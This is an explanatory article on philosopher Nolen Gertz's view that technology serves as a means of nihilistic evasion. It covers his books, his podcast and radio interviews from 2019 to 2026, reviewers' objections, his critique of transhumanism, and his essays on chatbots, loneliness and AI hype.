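# Nolen Gertz's podcast and radio interviews on technology, AI and nihilism

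## What does Nolen Gertz mean by saying that technology makes us nihilistic?

Nolen Gertz is an American philosopher whose work combines political philosophy, the philosophy of technology and existential phenomenology (the study of human life as people experience it). He is an associate professor of applied philosophy at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, and a senior researcher at the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology. In *Nihilism and Technology* (2018) and *Nihilism* (2019), he argued that people use technology to evade reality and avoid responsibility for their own lives, and that this evasion is nihilism. He has since made the same argument on podcasts and radio.

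Rowman & Littlefield published an updated edition of *Nihilism and Technology* (Gertz 2024). The contents list on Perlego's e-book page includes a new tenth chapter, "The AI Christ", and the publisher advertises added material on AI, ChatGPT and climate change. The new edition keeps the five case studies at the centre of the 2018 book.

Gertz's view is a little weaker than the word "makes" suggests. In a 2017 lecture, summarised by the Irish research centre ADAPT in *Is Technology Helping us Avoid Reality?* (2017), he argued that a nihilistic tendency already guides innovation, so devices become ever more useful for avoidance. He was blunter in *Why we don't want freedom of choice*, a print interview with Leiden University's newspaper, Mare, where he said, "The problem is us, the users." On his account, people want to escape, so they build and buy things that help them do it, which makes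 escape easier and more normal.

### Nihilism as evasion

"Nihilism is about evading reality rather than confronting it," Gertz writes in his 2019 book, as quoted in a blogger's long summary, A Puff of Absurdity's *Gertz's Nihilism* (2021). His definition differs from the ordinary use of the word, in which a nihilist is someone who thinks that nothing matters. It also differs from several senses he listed in a print interview, The Irish Times' *Why Nietzsche wouldn't go near social media*, such as the view that there is no real knowledge, no right and wrong, or no meaning to the universe or to life. In a 2020 print interview, del Val's *The Nihilist Smiled*, he acknowledged that many people would reject his definition and describe nihilism as the rejection of false beliefs.

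In a 2019 blog post on Philosophical Disquisitions, *Does Technology Induce Nihilism?*, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes metaphysical nihilism, the claim that there are no facts about value, from practical nihilism, which is behaving as if nothing one does matters. Gertz is writing about behaviour, so a person can hold firm convictions and still count as a nihilist. He makes this point in a 2025 essay, *Returning to Church Won't Save Us from Nihilism*, where he describes nihilism as "maintaining convictions that have no real significance".

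He takes two further terms from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). Passive nihilism is resignation and the search for comfort once people stop believing in their old values. Active nihilism is the destruction of empty values, which can make room for new ones. Gertz relies on the passive kind. In his account, passive nihilists adopt whatever values prevail, Christian or consumerist, and let them determine their choices. Danaher traces this idea mainly to Nietzsche but also to Jean-Paul Sartre, and explains Sartre's term "bad faith" as an apathetic refusal to take responsibility for one's own existence.

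Gertz reads Nietzsche as describing nihilism as a disease that he admits to having. Popular accounts often present Nietzsche as a champion of nihilism, and Gertz conceded to The Irish Times that Nietzsche "calls himself a nihilist so that doesn't help". On Gertz's reading, Christianity taught believers to look for their true life after death, and so to think little of the life they had. When faith weakened, people had a chance to decide for themselves what to value, but Nietzsche feared that they would make new gods and go on letting others choose for them. He saw some promise in active nihilism as a way out of the condition.

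### From priests to platforms

The 2018 book argues that people suffer because consciousness is a burden, choices are hard, and civilised life requires them to suppress many of their instincts. In the third essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Nietzsche asked how people bear this suffering. He described a figure he called the ascetic priest, who relieves pain by five methods but never treats its cause, so the patient gets worse.

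Gertz then adds that people still wanted relief after belief in God declined, and technology companies took over the priests' work. Gertz (2018) names the modern version of each method, and John Sullins's review, *Nihilism and Technology*, matches the same five names to the book's chapters.

| Nietzsche's method | How it dulls suffering | Gertz's modern form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hypnosis | Brings feeling and desire down to a minimum, like hibernation | Techno-hypnosis | Binge-watching on Netflix |
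| Mechanical activity | Fills the mind with routine and leaves little room for pain | Data-driven activity | Walking until a Fitbit shows the target number of steps |
| Petty pleasures | Give a small sense of superiority, often through doing good | Pleasure economics | Picking out a deserving project on Kickstarter |
| Joining the herd | Drowns dislike of oneself in the life of a group | Herd networking | Gathering followers on Facebook |
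| Orgies of feeling | Drive out pain with a stronger emotion, such as rage | Orgies of clicking | Joining an online mob against a stranger |

Pleasure economics is the least obvious of these. Nietzsche thought that people who help others do so partly for the pleasure of being the one who is able to help. Gertz develops this point in *What Nihilism Is Not*, an excerpt from the 2019 book, arguing that pity lets the giver feel superior to the needy, when the giver may only have been luckier, and that it directs effort to individuals and away from the injustice that made them needy. He also counts the dating app Tinder as pleasure economics, because its users get to accept or reject a stream of strangers. He told Mare that very few swipes lead to a date, so the thrill must lie in judging. This evidence is weak, because very few swipes would also lead to a date if everyone on Tinder wanted one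 and most of them were unlucky.

Nietzsche called the other four methods innocent, by modern standards, but he called orgies of feeling guilty because the excess makes the sick sicker afterwards. An online mob fits the description well, since the people in it feel better for an hour and somebody may lose a career.

Finally, Gertz argues that each new device relieves boredom or doubt more efficiently than the one before. People call this progress and stop asking what "better" means or why they needed relief. He describes this acceptance as passive nihilism.

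To explain how a device can do any of this, Gertz borrows from Don Ihde, an American philosopher who classified the ways technology shapes what its users perceive and do. Glasses become almost part of the body (an embodiment relation). A thermometer gives a reading that the user must interpret (a hermeneutic relation). People deal with a robot or a cash machine almost as they would with another person (an alterity relation), and central heating works unnoticed in the background. Gertz takes from this the idea that people and their devices influence each other. He thinks Martin Heidegger, the best-known philosophical critic of modern technology, ended up blaming an outside force for what had become of humanity, which excuses the people who use technology.

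Gertz adds "nihilism relations" to Ihde's scheme. Greenaway's *Nihilism and Technology* (2018) explains that in these relations people treat a technology as if they could not do otherwise. They say "I can't believe I spent all day on the computer" without acknowledging that they are declining to take responsibility for the day. Screens as such need not be at fault. In the 2017 lecture, Gertz suggested that interactive artworks and some video games can make people aware of their responsibility through alterity relations.

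### An evening of streaming

Suppose someone comes home from a job they dislike. In the quiet flat they would start to think about the job, so they turn on Netflix. When the first episode ends, the next one starts automatically. Four episodes later they go to bed, saying that the evening got away from them.

Watching Netflix after work illustrates every stage of the argument. The viewer suffers from the job and from the prospect of having to decide something about it. Relief comes from techno-hypnosis, in which feeling sinks to a low, steady level and thought stops. The nihilism relation is the viewer's use of autoplay. Gertz told Mare that Netflix first presented itself as a vast library, then found that viewers preferred recommendations: "We want to escape the freedom of choice because it's hard to choose." The job is no better in the morning, so the viewer does the same thing the next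 evening, and will call it progress if Netflix improves its recommendations.

People may find such activities meaningful, and may be happy doing them, but "that does not mean that these activities are not nihilistic", Gertz writes in a passage quoted by Poulos (2019) in *Netflix and Nil*, a review in The New Atlantis. Whether watching is nihilistic depends on why people watch, not on how many hours they spend doing it.

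Most people who watch television after work would say they do it because they are tired. The closest Gertz's writing comes to addressing this kind of ordinary rest is a remark about apathy in *What Nihilism Is Not*. He sees "an important difference between being apathetic and becoming apathetic": some people simply respond to the world with indifference, while others make themselves indifferent to be free of their feelings. Only becoming apathetic is nihilistic. Applied to television, the distinction would mean that a tired viewer who watches a film and can still think about the job on Saturday is not being nihilistic, while someone who watches the same film to avoid ever thinking about the job is.

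So the thesis does allow for rest in principle. But whether an evening of watching is restful or nihilistic depends on the viewer's motives, which are usually mixed, and Gertz gives no way of telling how much avoidance makes it nihilistic.

### What the reviewers disputed

Two of the academic reviews contain hardly any criticism. Greenaway, who teaches English and film, found the book convincing and liked its refusal to sort technologies into good and bad. Umbrello (2020), in *Nihilism and Technology*, agreed and added that, as a consequence, Gertz sees the danger in daily habits rather than existential risks. He also called the book closer to satire than to a dry academic text. He meant this as praise, but a philosopher who claims that a tendency explains how people live needs more evidence than a satirist who exaggerates it to make it visible.

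The hardest objections concern the word "reality". If nihilism is the evasion of reality, Gertz needs to explain what counts as real. Danaher doubts that anyone can fully leave reality, since real things happen to people in virtual environments too. He worries more about passivity, and points out that some games build skill and moral agency while television may not. Gertz could accept much of this, since he also rejects any split between a "real world" and a "cyber world", and his 2017 examples included video games. But if he does, the problem with an evening in front of a screen is that the viewer has given up acting, and describing it as fleeing reality adds little.

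James Poulos makes the same point from a Christian perspective. He admires Gertz's account of life online but disputes his treatment of religion. He argues that Gertz follows Nietzsche in blaming all of Christianity for a heresy, the gnostic belief that spirit is good and the body bad. Christians in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas hold that soul and body belong together in one created world, so their faith is not an escape from it. In his 2025 essay, Gertz argues that going to church merely to have faith in something deepens nihilism, but he is responding to the columnist David Brooks, who had welcomed faith of almost any kind. That argument does not answer Poulos, whose believer thinks that a particular doctrine is true. If that doctrine is true, turning to God is not an evasion of reality, and Gertz cannot show otherwise by defining it as one.

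Danaher also suspects a contradiction. Gertz seems to grant that there are no facts about value, which makes it unclear on what grounds he urges readers to prefer active nihilism to passive. In the 2019 book, Gertz ascribes to Nietzsche the view that life is meaningful, but only for those who live it, and that culture is to blame when life seems empty. If Gertz shares that view, he can consistently make the ethical claim that people ought to take charge of their own lives. As Danaher notes, this reading makes the critique less novel, since other philosophers of technology have made similar ones without the word "nihilism".

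For a related reason, Sullins wonders why Gertz stays so close to Nietzsche, when a concept of nihilism made for the present might have served better. He has a sharper complaint about the closing pages, where Gertz groups the philosophers Luciano Floridi, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Shannon Vallor with transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil. The three philosophers want people to judge each technology by whether it helps them flourish. Sullins says the grouping borders on a straw man, and he seems right, because Vallor criticises transhumanism in terms close to Gertz's own.

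Gertz ends his book by describing a way out, saying that passive nihilism is leading toward active nihilism as people tire of endless improvement and start to ask what it is for. Miller disputes this in *A Way out of Techno-limbo*, arguing that hypnosis and herd feeling should make people less likely to ask such questions, and that "Passivity begets passivity." Gertz's precedent is Nietzsche's story that Christian nihilism grew strong enough to destroy faith in the priests themselves. But in an interview with The Irish Times, Gertz came closer to Miller's view than the end of his book suggests. He said that people who tear down one church tend to build another, and that calls to delete Facebook soon produced articles about what the new Facebook should be.

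### What would count against the thesis

According to Gertz, happy people may be nihilists, and so may optimists, idealists, donors to charity and people who cultivate detachment. "Indeed you could yourself be a nihilist and have no idea," he writes. If denying that you are a nihilist is not evidence against it, and contentment counts as a symptom, it is hard to see what evidence could show that someone is not a nihilist.

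Gertz warns in *What Nihilism Is Not* that thinking "Everything is nihilism!" leads straight to "Nothing is nihilism!" He therefore distinguishes nihilists from pessimists, cynics and the apathetic. Pessimists dwell on despair and cynics face up to human dishonesty, so neither is evading anything, and the apathetic feel nothing that they would need to evade. He also describes something like a test, using a scene from the film *Annie Hall* in which a gloomy man asks a happy couple how they account for their happiness, and they answer that they are shallow and have no ideas. The couple's attempt to explain their happiness, rather than the happiness itself, shows that they are nihilists.

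Asking "why?" is a reasonable way to examine one's own evening watching television, but it is a poor test of other people. Many have good reasons they cannot put into words, and when they do give a reason, somebody must still judge whether it is empty.

The claim about technology is easier to check than the claim about any one person. Gertz told del Val that nihilism today differs from earlier nihilism mainly in degree, because devices have made it easier and more normal. Researchers could test this by asking people what they were putting off when they started watching, and then seeing whether heavy viewers neglect more of their troubles than they did before streaming, or than similar people who spend their evenings on something else. If they found no difference, Gertz could still describe how some people use Netflix, but he could no longer claim that Netflix makes the habit worse. The viewing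 statistics in his book cannot settle this, because they measure how long people watch and not what they are avoiding.

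## What has Gertz said on podcasts and radio, and how has it changed?

Since 2019 Gertz has discussed his argument on at least five programmes: Irish drive-time radio, a policy podcast in Brussels, the podcast of a Californian education company, a British philosophy podcast and an hour of American public radio. The producers published little text about each recording beyond a title and a few sentences of summary in their own words. Three print interviews, in U-Today (2019), The Irish Times and the Berlin magazine 032c (2020), are better sources for Gertz's own wording.

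### Worry and Netflix, 2019

On 11 July 2019 Gertz was a guest on *The Last Word with Matt Cooper*, the early-evening current affairs show on Today FM, a national commercial station in Ireland. No transcript or summary of the conversation seems to be public, so only the date and the host are certain.

A print interview from about the same time gives some idea of how he was explaining himself. Nesvarova interviewed him in *Another word for nihilism could be suicide* for U-Today, the University of Twente's news site, shortly before *Nihilism* went on sale that September. MIT had liked the manuscript of *Nihilism and Technology* but wanted something shorter that any bookshop could stock, so he wrote *Nihilism*, at half the length, to reach a wider public.

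He told Nesvarova that nihilism is destructive and "closer to optimism and idealism" than to pessimism. He said pessimists expect things to go badly, so they pay attention to how things are going. Optimists rely on hopes for the future and see no reason to change anything because they think all will be well. An optimist will not start a revolution, and he gave everyday examples too: "You will not quit your job, you will not yell at your professor".

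Gertz is too hard on optimists here. People who start revolutions usually think they can win, and plenty of pessimists stay in bad jobs because they expect the next one to be as bad. He seems to be targeting complacency, the belief that things will turn out fine whatever people do, and his argument works better against that.

He made a similar point about worry, which he said people treat as needless stress when it is part of taking responsibility, for example for the climate. He suspected that some politicians would be happier if the activist Greta Thunberg just reassured everybody.

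Gertz went further than the complaint that Netflix's recommendations spare viewers the effort of choosing. He argued that if being human is "a struggle to make choices", then people who let a device choose for them become more robotic while the device becomes more human. Much of this argument depends on its premise about being human. Someone who lets Netflix pick a film may be saving their attention for a more important decision, and ordering the dish of the day doesn't make anyone less human. Gertz also needs to show that people who stop making small choices get worse at large ones, or less willing to face them, and he did not argue for this in the interview.

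Nesvarova also asked why nihilism appealed to him personally. He talked about his first book, *The Philosophy of War and Exile*, in which he had tried to understand why so many soldiers killed themselves, and then about how people in general live. When she told him he hadn't really answered, he said, "I just feel it. I'm a nihilist." He attacks Facebook and Netflix in public but has accounts with both, which makes his book "a self-help book in a sense".

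The admission makes the argument more likeable, because Gertz includes himself in the criticism. It also counts a little against the hope, at the end of *Nihilism and Technology*, that people will start to ask what all the improvement is for, since Gertz had been asking for years and still had the accounts.

In the same interview he described a study he never got to do because the European Research Council rejected his funding application. He had wanted to examine how technology relates to suicide, anxiety and depression, including technologies designed to help depressed people, which he suspected make matters worse. The project could have tested part of his thesis by comparing the recovery of patients who used such a product with that of similar patients who didn't.

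### The pandemic, 2020

Gertz's next traceable broadcast was on 24 February 2020, when Dimitar Lilkov interviewed him for Brussels Bytes, the podcast of the Martens Centre. The centre is the think tank of the European People's Party, the main centre-right party in EU politics. Other episodes cover data protection, quantum computing and Russian disinformation, so the listeners probably work on European technology policy. The only published description is the title, Lilkov's *Nietzsche, nihilism and technology with Dr. Nolen Gertz* (2020). A lawmaker listening would presumably want to know what a law could do about a habit that users want to keep. Gertz did not discuss that question with U-Today or 032c.

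Within weeks most of Europe was in lockdown, and the crisis that people were supposedly ignoring was no longer distant. Del Val interviewed Gertz for 032c about a month after people had begun to stay at home. Gertz thought nihilism had helped cause the crisis and was shaping the response. He said people ordinarily treat death as something that happens to others, and leave it to professionals such as soldiers while they distract themselves. In his view, governments and citizens in China, the United States, Britain and Brazil had treated the first reports of the virus the same way, and people were now leaving it to doctors and nurses.

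The first half of this is persuasive, because several governments did play down the early reports, but the second half is less so. A person with no medical training who leaves medicine to doctors is not evading anything. In April 2020 doctors mainly asked most people to stay at home, so someone could spend the evening watching Netflix and still take the crisis seriously. Gertz may have felt the difficulty. In a tweet that del Val reprinted, he proposed a "Quarantine Routine" that starts with "Social Distancing" in the morning and gets to "Existential Distancing" by night, a fair joke about how a duty can turn into a retreat.

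Del Val had hoped that nihilists might be more enlightened than everyone else at such a time. Gertz replied that the most obvious nihilists on Twitter were Donald Trump supporters who had gone from calling the virus a hoax to saying that death isn't so bad. He explained that "Believing in nothing makes it very easy to contradict yourself". Here he used nihilism in its everyday sense of believing in nothing, whereas he normally uses it to mean evasion. Calling the virus a hoax is a form of evasion, but a person could do that and still be uncomfortable with contradicting themselves, or be comfortable with contradiction without evading anything.

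He then said that Trump "publicly admits he's a nihilist every day". Del Val objected that Trump had never called himself one, and that no public figure with money or influence to lose would. Gertz conceded that Trump hadn't used the word, but said he "just talks like one and acts like one". His evidence was that Trump kept asking "What do you have to lose?" when urging Americans to try untested drugs. That doesn't show much, since a dying patient with no other treatment might ask the same question and care a great deal about the answer. Gertz had a better reply to the point about stigma. He recalled the outrage over a jacket Melania Trump wore with the words "I really don't care, do u?" on it. The outrage soon passed, and he thought a public figure who admitted to nihilism could also get away with it by calling it a joke or a misunderstanding.

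Del Val also asked why people think of nihilists as men. Gertz answered that nihilism takes a certain amount of privilege, which men in patriarchal societies are more likely to have. His example was nineteenth-century Russia, where activists who called themselves Nihilists tried to destroy what they saw as tyranny, mostly by assassination, and killed the Tsar in 1881. They acted on behalf of the serfs, he said, "because the serfs were too busy being serfs to be revolutionary themselves". He added that nihilism often leads people to cling to tradition, and that nihilistic men therefore help to keep patriarchy going.

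The remark about privilege is hard to reconcile with his account of technology. In *Nihilism and Technology*, the people who need relief are suffering, and an exhausted employee on the sofa is not obviously privileged. Gertz could reply that phones and streaming subscriptions have made a former luxury cheap, which would fit his view that technology has made nihilism easier without changing what it is.

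### Comfort while the world burns, 2022

On 28 March 2022 Gertz appeared on Singularity's podcast, hosted by Steven Parton. Singularity began in California as Singularity University, which the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded to teach executives about fast-moving technologies. Its audience probably includes many people who expect technology to solve the world's largest problems. Gertz attacks Kurzweil, among others, at the end of his 2018 book.

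Parton's *The Nihilism and Philosophy of Technology* has the fullest description of the five programmes, and the only one that gives a conclusion. The topics were hedonism, the need for struggle and apathy towards the world's challenges. Gertz concluded, in the producers' words, that technology lets people stay comfortable and nihilistic "while the world burns around us", and that they must "embrace responsibility" to restore a balance to their lives.

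"Balance" is a mild word for a follower of Nietzsche, and it doesn't describe active nihilism, the alternative in Gertz's books. A company that sells meditation apps could endorse a more balanced life without changing its business. The word may well be the producers' and not Gertz's.

It is harder to say whether comfort makes people apathetic, because Gertz's own Russian example suggests the opposite. He says the serfs were too busy to rebel, and better-off people with free time did it for them. If comfort can free people to act as well as excuse them from acting, Gertz has to explain why it now mostly excuses them, as his claim about a burning world implies. He would probably answer that devices fill people's free time before they can use it for anything else. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who gain an hour of leisure now spend less of it on politics or volunteering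 than people did before smartphones.

### Learning to live with nihilism, 2024 and 2026

Gertz explores the history of nihilism in two episodes of a podcast series on the meaning of life from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a British organisation that runs philosophy festivals for the general public. The second episode, part of IAI's *Does life have meaning?*, has no year, but its description advertises a London festival on 21 and 22 September and lists Gertz as an associate professor. Those dates fell on a weekend in 2019 and 2024, and he was still an assistant professor when he spoke to Parton in 2022, so the episode must date from 2024, though the talk itself may be older.

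IAI's description differs in tone from Parton's. IAI defines nihilism as "the abandonment of all fundamental beliefs", acknowledges that this may seem hopeless, and presents Gertz as showing that nihilism has potential and that people can learn to live with it in a technological age. His IAI speaker page, *Nolen Gertz*, quotes him making a similar point: nihilism risks cutting people off from anything good or true, "Yet believing in nothing has positive potential."

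Two years later he was on *The Colin McEnroe Show*, an hour-long programme from Connecticut Public, an NPR member station. The University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz interviewed about nihilism* (2026) gives the broadcast date as 26 March 2026. Connecticut Public's *How nihilism can help us find meaning in this moment* (2026) bills the series as "public radio's most eclectic, eccentric weekday program". It introduces the episode with the question of what it would mean if nothing mattered, and lists nihilism online and in children's books as topics. Only the recording shows which of these subjects Gertz discussed and what he said about them.

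Gertz has also given interviews to BBC World, Al Jazeera and Austrian public radio, according to IAI's speaker page, which gives no dates or subjects for them. The page also lists an interview for Irish national independent radio, which is probably the conversation with Cooper. Partial episode lists for Marx's *Tech Won't Save Us*, a left-wing podcast about the technology industry, do not include Gertz as a guest. The lists cover a little over half of the podcast's run, including its first seventeen months, most of 2022 and most of 2026.

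### The claims that recur

Five claims come up more than once. The table's middle column is based on the producers' titles and descriptions, and the right-hand column is based on what Gertz said in print.

| Claim | On air | In print |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort is a way of evading reality | Singularity (2022) | U-Today (2019), on Netflix and optimism; 032c (2020), on distraction from death |
| People grow apathetic while a crisis gets worse | Singularity (2022) | U-Today, on the climate; 032c, on the virus |
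| People need struggle | Singularity (2022) | U-Today, on making choices |
| People should take responsibility | Singularity (2022) | U-Today, on worry |
| Nihilism can be put to good use | IAI (2024), Connecticut Public (2026) | The Irish Times, with doubts |

The first four claims come from a single broadcast. They recur because Gertz had already made them in print, two or three years before he spoke to Parton, and the close match suggests that Singularity's summary is fair. He probably made them to Cooper and Lilkov as well, but the titles of those programmes are no evidence that he did.

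His examples change with the news. In 2019 he talked about Netflix, Facebook and the climate, and in the spring of 2020 about the virus and Trump. By 2026 the advertised subject was nihilism online, which he had discussed briefly with del Val in 2020. He told del Val that more young people seemed happy to call themselves nihilists on the internet, and wondered what they took the word to mean, since teenage rebellion often ends in conformity. He also remembered looking over his friends' shoulders as they played video games, whereas his son's generation watches strangers play on YouTube. He thought the pastime was much the same, and that technology had multiplied the opportunities for it.

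The larger change seems to be in whether Gertz thinks nihilism is bad. In 2019 he answered "Yes" when Nesvarova asked if he believed it was destructive, and in 2026 he was a guest on a programme about how it can help people find meaning. The evidence that his view has softened is weak, though, because producers choose titles, the IAI talk has no date, and in his 2025 essay on churchgoing he still wrote about nihilism as something that people sink deeper into. The idea that nihilism can help people was already in his 2018 book, as active nihilism, and he expressed doubts about it to The Irish Times.

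A better explanation is that "nihilism" means different things on different programmes. Gertz complained to Nesvarova that everyone had been using the word since Trump's election without explaining it, and that there was more to it than "nothing matters, who cares". Yet IAI and Connecticut Public both introduced him with something close to that everyday meaning. The hopeful claim makes most sense in that sense of the word, because someone who has lost their old beliefs is free to look for better ones, while someone who is evading reality has to stop doing so first. A listener who heard the Singularity episode and then Connecticut Public's could therefore reasonably wonder whether nihilism was a problem or a solution.

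## How far does the argument reach to AI, Silicon Valley's ideas and longtermism?

None of the published descriptions of Gertz's broadcasts mentions chatbots, AI hype or human extinction. The evidence for his views on AI comes from his books and two articles he wrote for the IAI's website. His criticism of Silicon Valley is older and starts with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. In the 2018 book he treats transhumanism as Silicon Valley's philosophy and argues that it continues the nihilism Nietzsche found in Christianity.

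### The posthuman in God's place

Most transhumanists no longer believe in heaven, but like Nietzsche's Christians they judge life as it is against something better, in their case a future, improved human being. As Greenaway explains the argument, they see the flaws of human life as accidents of history that technology can correct, and they put a "yet-to-appear perfected techno-human" in God's place.

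Gertz calls the result "Traditional Moral Values 2.0". Transhumanists hope engineers will provide the escape from sickness, death and bodily weakness that religious believers hoped for. Umbrello describes the radical technology as a façade for traditional values. Gertz counts transhumanists as passive nihilists because they have not asked whether those values deserve to survive.

He also thinks technology's leaders have taken up preaching. In Sullins's account of the book, they point out people's weaknesses until people dislike themselves, then promise that apps and devices will let them rise above those weaknesses. Gertz grants that people are using technology to become what they want to be, but in a passage quoted by Poulos, he writes that they do so because "we do not want the reality in which we find ourselves". He would like people to ask why someone is unhappy in a place before using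 technology to make that person happier there. By that standard, a company with exhausted staff should look at their shifts before giving them a meditation app.

The philosopher Max More, who gave the modern movement its name in 1990, had published most of the transhumanist reply before Gertz's book came out. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) describes a philosophy of rejecting faith, valuing "existence in our current life" and taking charge of the future instead of praying for a better one. Posthumans would be free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, though More expects them to have other troubles. On this view, a person who wants to cure cancer wants more life, so it is odd to accuse them of running away from it. Personal responsibility, which Gertz says people use technology to avoid, is one of the movement's stated principles.

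The dispute also concerns the body. Gertz traces nihilism to dualism, the belief that the mind is good and unlimited and the body a bad limit on it. Some transhumanists hope to move their minds onto computers, which sounds like the same belief. But according to More, most transhumanists are functionalists, who think a mind consists of what its states do and must always run on something physical, though not necessarily a brain. They therefore don't believe in a separate soul, but they can still object to having a body that ages, and that objection is closer to what bothers Gertz.

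Both sides also claim Nietzsche. In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, More (2010) reports that Nietzsche's call for people to overcome themselves directly influenced his own founding essays. He agrees with Nietzsche that nihilism is a transitional stage, and thinks people now have the means to leave it behind. But he rejects eternal recurrence, Nietzsche's idea that everything will repeat exactly as it was, because he considers it bizarre metaphysics that leaves no room for progress. He suggests that Nietzsche kept the idea as the ultimate affirmation of the real world. Someone who would live this life again only after improving it has not affirmed it in that sense, so Gertz has the better claim to Nietzsche on this point. Nietzsche could be wrong, though, and people don't have to want their illnesses to recur.

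The transhumanist reply succeeds on disease and early death. A diabetic who injects insulin also treats a fault in the human body as something to fix, so Gertz can't object to transhumanists on that ground alone. He does better with a question Shannon Vallor puts to people who promise freedom from sickness and death, in a passage Sullins quotes: "do we hear as clearly what they want to free us for?" More's answer is perpetual progress, with no final state of perfection. This weakens the comparison with heaven, but it comes close to what Gertz criticises at the end of his book, trying to become better "only for the sake of being better".

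A doctor who saves a patient's life doesn't also have to give the patient a purpose for living. People who lived to 150 would have more time to look for one themselves. Gertz's criticism fits people who put off living until the technology arrives, but he would need to show that this is typical of transhumanists.

### Playing catch with a wall

Gertz turned to AI companions in an article for IAI that had appeared by February 2024. Gertz, in *ChatGPT: the route to loneliness?*, finds the wish to talk to a machine disturbing but understandable, and gives an argument for each reaction. The disturbing side goes roughly like this:

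1. People can talk back, which turns a monologue into a dialogue.
2. A chatbot only reflects what its user puts in, like a brick wall returning a ball. The game looks like catch, but it has one player.
3. So someone who prefers a chatbot to a person presumably wants somebody to talk at, and not somebody to talk with.

The second premise is wrong about what comes back. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a deposit can learn of a law they had never heard of, whereas a wall returns only the ball thrown at it. Gertz allows that the ball may seem to return unpredictably to a player who doesn't understand geometry, but the tenant is surprised because the answer contains information that was new to them. That information draws on things other people wrote, so the exchange is more like using a library. The comparison works better as a point about company. If chatbots experience nothing, there is no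 one else in the conversation, however good the answer is.

The third step is also doubtful. A person may talk to a chatbot at two in the morning simply because everyone they know is asleep.

The other half of the article gives a kinder explanation. Conversation takes people outside their own experience, and a chatbot might do this better than a person, since people hold back to be polite and a machine feels no anxiety or shame. Users may feel less shame too, and can confess things to it that they would hide from anyone whose opinion they feared, much as people open up to a baby or a cat. Gertz accepts that it makes sense to look for listeners who don't judge, though the conversation will be one-sided.

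IAI's editors say in their introduction that he concludes even the most optimistic story of connection "could lead to danger". His books suggest what the danger might be. A chatbot could soothe people as Nietzsche's priest did. A man who tells it about his drinking, for example, may feel better while nobody who could help him knows. Because the chatbot can't condemn him, it can't forgive him either. But he may be practising what he will say to his wife, in which case the chatbot has helped him face the problem. Philosophy can't settle which happens more often.

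### Are heavy users lonelier?

In March 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI released two studies linking frequent chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence (Nolan, *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, 2025). The Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* gives the number of users studied as 1,000. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less, according to MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*. The researchers also analysed millions of interactions. Only a small number of users relied on ChatGPT for emotional support, but they were among its heaviest users.

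Gertz would expect this pattern, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonely. Loneliness may instead lead people to use it more, as MIT Media Lab acknowledges. Someone who has just moved to a new city, for example, will see fewer friends and have more free evenings to type. To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to randomly assign lonely people to have a chatbot companion or go without one, then compare how much time the two groups spent with other people some months later. The argument also can't describe what most people do with ChatGPT, because only a small number of users seek emotional support from it.

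Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, and his co-authors found around the end of 2024 that people felt significantly less lonely after talking to chatbots programmed to respond with empathy. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* adds that the effect held "at least for a short time". This counts against the view that talking to a machine is always empty, but less against Gertz, who expects relief and doubts that it cures anything. It would be a serious problem for his argument if the relief lasted for months and people went out more because of it.

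Some lonely users also want more than an echo. *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT* (2024) analyzes conversations in which people used ChatGPT for something other than the tasks it was marketed for. In the conversations that its authors classified as lonely, 37% of users sought advice or validation. Validation fits the picture of a wall well enough, but a person asking for advice wants to hear something they haven't thought of. The figure doesn't separate the two groups. The authors also considered ChatGPT riskier than chatbots built for lonely people, because nobody had designed it for them.

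### Hype and evasion

Gertz begins his other IAI article, *The day the AI dream died* (undated), by recalling a festival debate in which Kenneth Cukier, an editor at The Economist, called his view of technology unnecessarily pessimistic. Cukier admitted to being perhaps "Panglossian", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. He held that technology had caused much of the world's trouble, including climate change, but that "it's going to be technology that is going to help us overcome it". The debate is probably *Do we need technological progress?*, which IAI released as a podcast and which also featured the medical historian Caitjan Gainty.

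IAI's editors introduce the article by saying that the hype around AI has started to wear off. They say Gertz suggests that people rely on AI less to solve problems than to escape harsh realities, and asks whether it is a saviour or a distraction that feeds profits. The publisher's blurb for the 2024 edition of his book, reprinted in the University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give talk on "Nihilism and Technology"*, says the book will explain "why AI doesn't exist" and "why ChatGPT shouldn't exist".

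Gertz makes two separate complaints about AI. One is that the machines do less than their makers say, and whether this is true can change with each new model. The other is that people rely on AI to evade their lives. This is a claim about users, so it could be right even if the first is wrong.

The first no longer holds up as a general verdict. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A company can still oversell a particular product, but nobody can sensibly dismiss the whole technology as a fantasy. If "AI doesn't exist" means only that such systems lack a mind, then it isn't a claim about what they can do, and their abilities don't refute it.

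The second claim can hold even if AI is capable. Suppose a man owes his sister an apology and asks a chatbot to write it. If the letter is stiff, he has to rewrite it and thinks about what he did as he does so, but if it is moving, he can send it without thinking. A better chatbot therefore makes it easier for him to avoid what he needed to face. He doesn't have to believe any hype about AI, either. According to Poulos's account of the 2018 book's argument, technology improves on God because it lets people escape their humanity without having to believe in anything.

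What AI can do still matters in deciding which uses are evasions. An engineer who uses it to design a better battery is working on climate change, and Cukier is right to that extent. Gertz's criticism applies much better to a government that puts off cutting emissions because it is sure some future AI will remove the carbon. In private life, whether a use is an evasion depends on whether the person should have faced the task themselves. The brother should have written the apology himself, whereas someone can let a machine check a proof without becoming a nihilist.

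### Extinction and longtermism

No available source shows Gertz rejecting the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The closest is a contrast between daily habits and existential risks, but this is a paraphrase by a reviewer, Umbrello, and concerns technology in general. The blurb for the 2024 edition uses the phrase "existential threat", but for environmental disaster. Someone can think that people wrongly treat AI as a saviour and also think that it could kill them.

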